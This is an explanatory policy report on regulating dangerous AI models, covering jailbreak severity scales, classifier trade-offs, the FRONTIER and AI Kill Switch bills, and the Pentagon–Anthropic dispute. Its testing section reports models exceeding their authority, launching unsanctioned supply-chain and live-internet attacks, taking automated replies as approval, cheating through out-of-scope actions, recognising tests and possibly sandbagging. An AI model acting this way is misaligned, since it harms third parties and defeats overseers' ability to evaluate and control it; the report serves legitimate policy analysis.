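The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is treated as informational only.

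Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw shortly before that would have rated as serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's technique would also score zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. The rating would depend entirely on a test run by the company that sells the model. A regulator using the scale would need to run this comparison itself or have an independent tester run it.

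The Frontier Model Forum has since published version 1.0 of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the framework scores almost the same four qualities from zero to three and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most and limits how high or low the final rating can go. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.

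The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. As of 4 December, no government appears to have adopted either version of the scale. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kumari notes in *Explained*, so a regulator that copied the scale unchanged would let developers write the test for their own products.

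Both scales also rate one known jailbreak at a time. They can help a regulator decide whether a developer must fix it within a day or a month, but not estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Neither scale covers biological weapons, where a comparison with existing tools would be harder to test safely.

### What classifier errors cost

A developer can usually make a classifier catch more harmful requests by letting it block more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer can choose between two classifier settings.

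| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked by mistake | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Number of harmless requests blocked | About 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 300 |

The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 200,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 22,000 for each harmful request stopped. This could be worthwhile if a missed request might help someone start an epidemic, but may not be if it would reveal a software flaw that other tools can find. Even at the looser setting, nearly everyone the classifier blocks has done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are so rare.

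The catch rate also overstates the protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The stricter setting would reduce that to about 10%. Suspending accounts after five blocked requests would help, since an attacker would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at the looser setting. But a programmer who sends 500 harmless requests would expect five false alarms, and would lose the account.

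A regulator would need many test requests to tell the two settings apart. By the same rule of thumb as before, it would have to run about 3,000 harmful requests without a miss to be confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

These percentages also depend on what counts as harmful. Anthropic divides cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual use" (work that helps both attackers and defenders), and benign uses. It blocks high-risk requests, including the authorised break-in tests that security firms perform for clients, because a classifier can't determine who is asking or whether they have permission. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin. A developer could lower its reported rate of false alarms by labelling more of this work as harmful.

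If a regulator tested only harmful requests, a developer could pass by making its model refuse almost everything, so the regulator would also have to limit how often the model refuses harmless requests. Some benchmarks already test both. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless version and found that models made different trade-offs between risk and usefulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives models higher scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

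### What a model does unprompted

Jailbreak tests measure how well safeguards resist a person who wants something harmful. They provide little evidence about whether an agent will exceed its authority while doing a legitimate task. To test for that, a regulator could give the model ordinary work in a setting where it is able to exceed its authority, and count how often it does.

AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In the test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated everything around it, so its actions could not affect real systems. AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

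Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed such an attack.

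These figures don't show how often the public version would attack anyone, because OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. They also depend on both how often a model attempts attacks and how often it succeeds, so part of the increase may reflect GPT-6 Astra's greater ability.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. It says GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was flagged about half as often for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be true, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday coding but worse in a hacking exercise, where the task itself involves attacking systems. A regulator that saw only one of these tests would be misled.

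Real incidents make the simulation harder to dismiss. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

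Milder rule-breaking is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tested in AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Cheating can also distort a licensing test, since a model that breaks the rules to find the answer may appear more capable than it is.

### Secret tests and models that recognise them

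The questions in a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also deliberately train against them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Trump's executive order of June 2026 went further by calling for a classified cyber benchmark.

Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can judge the Zero Energy results because AISI disclosed the set-up error that helped the models. If a classified test contained a similar error, a developer might lose its licence without learning why, and a court would have little to review. The regulator could publish its methods, pass marks and error rates while keeping the questions secret. If a developer appealed, an independent expert with security clearance could examine the questions. The regulator could also publish old questions as it replaced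 them.

A model may still recognise a test when the questions are secret. If it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, it could get a licence and then behave differently in use. It might also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI says the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results is the model's awareness of the simulation, and OpenAI says that awareness of evaluations limits its own results.

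The 29.2% figure could be too low if GPT-6 Astra restrained itself because it suspected a test, or too high for the real world if it attacked more freely because it thought the targets were imaginary.

Better disguises may not stop models from recognizing tests. When AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but OpenAI says auditors also need methods that don't depend on this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that developers may have to consider model abilities that make assessments unreliable.

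A regulator could rely less on staged tests by comparing their results with records of the model's real work, starting with the developer's internal use. If the model exceeded its authority much more often at work than in the tests, the regulator would know that the model could recognise the tests too easily. AISI based its GPT-6 Astra simulation on earlier incidents and thinks testers could do this much more widely. Such simulations would still miss kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model has shown, and AISI describes finding those as an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

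## How would the main legislative proposals work?

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed none of the five main US proposals for controlling dangerous AI models. Only Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to charter AI companies would create a true licence, because a developer would need permission before acting. Under the other four, a developer could go ahead unless the government stopped it. Most of them would also require developers to disclose information, undergo audits or report incidents.

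Two of the five proposals are bills before the U.S. House of Representatives. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

The other three are drafts or outlines. Senators are negotiating a bill whose terms Reuters learned mostly from unnamed sources, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has privately given members of Congress. Jayapal, a Democrat, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October but has not introduced a bill, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

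| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | Jayapal's charters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced bill | Introduced bill | Draft, no published text | Private draft | Outline |
| Type | Power to halt, with audits and disclosure | Power to halt, with incident reports | Power to halt, with a duty of care | Power to halt through a court, with outside evaluation and disclosure | Licence |
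| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Operators earning at least $500m a year from a system that cost over $100m in computing | Developers of the most advanced models | The largest developers | Every "AI company", a term not yet defined |
| What triggers action | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a system resisting shutdown | A judgement that a model is unsafe | A near-term risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | An application to operate, or to release a high-risk system |
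| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not settled | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Congress or a new authority |
| Burden of proof | On Commerce, at a hearing within the department | No standard set | Not reported | On Commerce, as the party asking for the order | On the company |
| Remedy | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Slow, restrict or shut down the system | Block the release | Block release or use | Refuse permission, or shut the system down |
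| Appeal | Hearing, then a court once the order is final | Petition to the Secretary, then a court | Federal court | Presumably the ordinary appeal from a judge's order | None published |

### Audits and registration in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on it by the time of release and tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the department and hire an outside auditor every year.

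A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, so registration resembles a licence in that respect. To register, the developer only has to supply details such as its owners and contacts and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no power to reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

The annual audit also checks only whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. A stricter check applies only to developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years. They must hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether their protections are adequate, including for models they use only internally. The organisation must report at least every six months.

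These verifiers do need a licence. Each applicant, a private organisation, proposes its own tests and methods for measuring safeguards, and Commerce must find every part of the plan adequate before granting the licence. The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A verifier would have to compare, for example, faster medical research with a small chance of an epidemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

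To discourage lenient verifiers, the bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be badly protected, unless the verifier had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which reduces the financial risk of a careless assessment. Later regulations would specify when a developer must carry out the verifier's recommendations.

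Commerce may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the department will need Congress to bring those models under the law.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could be limited to certain users or uses, or to the period when a particular safeguard is missing.

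The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department must show the developer its information and prove that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary may choose the hearing officer.

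A provisional order lapses after 45 days or, if the developer has asked for a hearing, a week after the decision, whichever comes first. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it based on new findings.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period without a judge considering the evidence. Once an order was final, a federal district court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. This standard favours the government, because a judge who thinks the Secretary made the wrong choice may still have to uphold the order.

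Anthropic would still have been better off in June under this bill. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order and identify any fix that could remove the risk. Anthropic could have applied at once to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have had to answer within 14 days. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The public might have seen little, since the Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones.

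The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other powers to restrict a model for other reasons. Commerce could say, for instance, that it was imposing an export control to keep a model from Chinese spies. A developer that doubted this explanation would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

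### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. They would use these controls on orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the government would have no switch of its own. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials might limit access or disable one capability before considering a full shutdown.

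The Secretary can act only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100m of economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

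Only the third of these requires a minimum level of harm. The Secretary could intervene if an agent hid one trivial action from its monitors, although the response must be proportionate. Mythos 5's attempt to pass off its code as a human's might qualify if it happened in a system the bill covers. The bill is therefore aimed mainly at systems that exceed their authority on their own, and is poorly suited to jailbreaks.

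The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and other structured testing. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that attack began in an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack also involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Officials could argue that the agents left the test when they reached a real company's computers, but a clearer definition would avoid the dispute.

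The bill may also not cover new models, because it covers a company only if "such technology" earned at least $500m in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading the bill could not have applied to it before 2027. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment, and could use that rule to cover new models.

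A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary gave no answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require the court to expedite its review. Defying an order could cost up to $20m a day.

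### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

According to Stan, the Senate draft would give developers a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

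In September there was still no agreement on how much power the Senate draft should give the government or who should run the safety tests. The draft would be a licensing law if it required the government to approve every advanced model before release. If it let officials step in only when they found a danger, it would work more like the FRONTIER Act.

Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describe it, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act to block a model's release or use, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It could do so only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

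Anthropic lost two products to an order that no judge had approved, so it has an interest in this rule. The rule would also protect its competitors and make favouritism harder, because officials would have to present evidence to someone outside the administration. Federal judges can grant temporary orders within a day in an emergency, so the extra step need not take long. The bigger problem is that a judge without technical training would have to assess a new kind of danger quickly, perhaps using classified evidence.

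The draft would also require covered developers to test their models and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds. These reviews and reports would help the department learn of a danger in time to go to court.

The harm threshold is high. Baker Botts note that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed caused more than $1bn of damage or widespread deaths. The power could still be used, because it depends on the risk of such harm rather than on harm that has already occurred. But a judge would have little experience to draw on in deciding whether a prediction of harm on that scale was credible.

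### Jayapal's charters

Broadband Breakfast describes a system with two levels of permission. An AI company worth $1bn or more would need a charter from Congress, while a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need renewal after 10 years. A company with a charter would still need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system, and would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government testing facility.

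Requiring approval before release would place the burden of proof on the developer. Officials would not have to learn of a danger in time, as they would when using the powers to halt a release. However, a model with an undiscovered jailbreak could still pass the government's test.

The charter itself is a weak tool for controlling a single model, because a decade is a long time in AI development and withdrawing a charter would close a whole company. The charter would also increase the risk of political abuse that critics see in licensing, because a large company's right to operate would depend on a vote in Congress, and its rivals, unions and customers could all lobby over the terms.

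Much of Jayapal's plan has little to do with AI systems bypassing their safety constraints. Companies could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and their boards would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Amazon, for example, offers cloud computing and develops its own models, so it would presumably have to separate the two businesses. These terms would give many companies a reason to oppose the plan even if they accepted safety tests.

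The framework would also require companies to maintain an emergency shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. Jayapal has not yet defined "AI company" or explained how the ownership rules would apply to particular corporate structures.

### The rules in the EU and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act already includes a power to take a model off the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but those with the most capable models must notify it and must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93 it can then require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a developer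 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Illinois has enacted an audit law for AI developers, but a proposed federal law could override it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risks. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws already passed, but the ban on enforcement suggests that it does.

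### One narrow jailbreak under each design

Suppose a researcher finds a narrow jailbreak in a model with hundreds of millions of users, and other tools can already do almost everything the jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic describes the June jailbreak in similar terms.

**Jayapal's charters** could stop the model fastest. If the model counted as high-risk, the government would have tested it before release, and finding the jailbreak might have delayed that release. Once the model was in use, an inspector could shut it down by direct order. The published framework sets no minimum level of danger for such an order and gives the company no way to appeal, so the company's recourse would depend on the eventual bill.

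The **FRONTIER Act** would probably not allow a lasting shutdown over a jailbreak that adds little, because such a jailbreak is unlikely to create an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1bn of damage. The developer would not have to report the jailbreak, since the bill's list of critical safety incidents covers events such as stolen weights and loss of control. But a Secretary who overestimated the danger could issue a provisional order that took effect as soon as the developer received it and made the model unavailable for up to 45 days. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would get a decision within 30 days.

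The FRONTIER Act's wording could also cause trouble for a developer that relied on a comparison with other models, as Anthropic did in June. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the bill counts only assistance that "is not publicly available", which seems to help the developer if rival models offer the same assistance. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information applies only when the information comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer would be safer showing that an ordinary website had already described the flaws.

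The **AI Kill Switch Act** would probably not require the model to be shut down, because the jailbreak has killed nobody and the system has not resisted shutdown or hidden anything. An aggressive official might still argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. If the Secretary accepted that argument, a shutdown order would take effect immediately and could last indefinitely while the company challenged it in court. The exception for structured testing would probably cover a researcher's discovery of the jailbreak, but it would not cover an attacker's use of the same technique.

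**Anthropic's draft** would very probably keep the model available. Commerce would have to convince a judge that a minor jailbreak could soon lead to a catastrophe, and the model would stay online until the judge agreed. Of the five designs, this one protects customers best against an official's mistake. It would also cause the longest delay if the jailbreak was worse than it looked.

The **Senate draft** could produce either result, because nobody has published its definition of an unsafe model. Cruz has said he is working with Klobuchar and Thune on biological and nuclear threats, according to Stan. A bill limited to those threats would not cover a cyber jailbreak. The reported power is to block a release, and it is unclear whether it would extend to a model already in use.

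In the EU, the Commission could ask for documents or a fix, but a recall would be hard to defend for a jailbreak that added so little. Under the Illinois audit law, users would keep access to the model, though an auditor might examine how the developer responded to the jailbreak.

### The outlook in Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune and Cruz will therefore lose the posts from which they led the Senate talks. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

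Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. House Democrats strengthened his position by electing him caucus chair on 18 November, but the bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Little time remains to move it through both chambers.

The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan, one of its two authors, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, so the Illinois audit law could remain in force wherever it is stricter. She also wants more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte, the other author, has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She published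 an outline on 19 November but no bill text.

Other members want to address bypasses more directly. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act that would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. Because this rule depends on what the software is designed to do, it would need an exception for safety-testing tools. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards. Taken literally, that could make it a crime to produce a reduced-safeguard version such as Mythos 5, even for approved defenders.

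Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that goes further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the release of AI superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. Existing models might meet the definition, depending on how that criterion combines with the others.

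AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, and that members still disagreed about overriding state rules. Public opinion favours some action, with 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll saying AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.

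A power to halt dangerous models, combined with audits, is more likely to become law than a licence. Both House bills have published text and Republican sponsors, whereas Jayapal has not yet turned her framework into a bill. Even the milder bills would need the votes of at least four Republican senators, because most legislation requires 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and resists anything that could slow it down. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

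## Can a licensing law bind a country's own military?

Congress could require the US armed forces to hold a licence before they use a reduced-safeguard version of an AI model. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. Congress used this power, for example, in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which limited military interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual. Enforcing a licence requirement would be harder, because most licensing authorities belong to the executive branch. An official who refused the Pentagon a licence would answer to the same president as the defence secretary who wanted it.

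### Military exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act expressly exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the user, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sells the same system to the public and to an army must still follow the Act for the public product, but a separate version made only for military or intelligence use is exempt. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which gave the Act's drafters little room to regulate it.

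Even without such a clause, the main US bills would not cover most military use, because they place duties on companies. The FRONTIER Act regulates developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act regulates large operators. The Pentagon would normally be a customer, with no duties under either bill. If it trained a frontier model itself, the FRONTIER Act, read literally, might require it to publish a report on the model by the time of release, but the Pentagon might never release a secret model.

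Older licensing systems differ in how they treat the military. The Federal Aviation Administration does not certify military aircraft, and the armed services decide whether their own aircraft are safe to fly. But the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens in the US, does cover military laboratories. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, ordered the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick to stop work on those pathogens because of safety failures, and the institute resumed some of it in November. A civilian agency can therefore stop a military activity, at least for research that can be delayed a few months.

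### The contract and its two limits

No licensing law applied when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models with reduced safeguards for national security customers. The commercial Claude's safeguards can detect harmful activity and intervene while it is happening. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and blocks nothing based on them. Anthropic also allowed military customers to use its models for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the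 contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

The Pentagon accepted this arrangement at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. In talks that autumn about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the same two limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

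Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Engineers can test that claim about the product, and it may stop being true. On surveillance, Anthropic said AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. That is partly a view about what the law should forbid, and a software company has no special authority on that.

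Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

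### The ban and the designations

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

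The designation that Lin reviewed rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role. But if Michael described the meeting correctly, a commander who needed an exception during an attack would have had good reason to object.

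Evidence in the lawsuit contradicted his fear that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An update requires a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government's conduct also made the danger look less serious. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". By April, senior officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its first Mythos model.

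### Why the two courts differed

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

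| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security law |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, taking data or other manipulation |
| Anthropic's control of the model | None after installation | Enough, through training and new versions |
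| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks, which do not include a company openly arguing over a contract. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the word does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case and accepted that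 Anthropic might have "noble intentions".

The judges also examined different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The appeal judges reviewed a narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them. A boycott that extends far beyond military work looks more like punishment than a refusal to use a product does.

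The courts seem to disagree about procedure. Lin found no emergency that would excuse the Pentagon from hearing Anthropic first. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest under section 4713, and the appeal judges were reluctant to second-guess him during a war. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

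Katsas's main concern was that a weapon or defence system might not work. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his finding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a critical system might "fail to engage". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation by then. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

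On the facts before Lin, the Pentagon would test any update before installing it. The majority's worry has some basis, because testing could still miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. The incident the government cited repeatedly in California involved the CDC's use of the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve it.

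Henderson thought the majority had given the defence secretary too much power. In her view, a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026) criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was concerned about.

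Under the majority's reading, if a licence required a developer to train certain refusals into every model, the Pentagon could treat those refusals as manipulation and exclude the developer for complying with its licence. Congress would have to say which law prevails.

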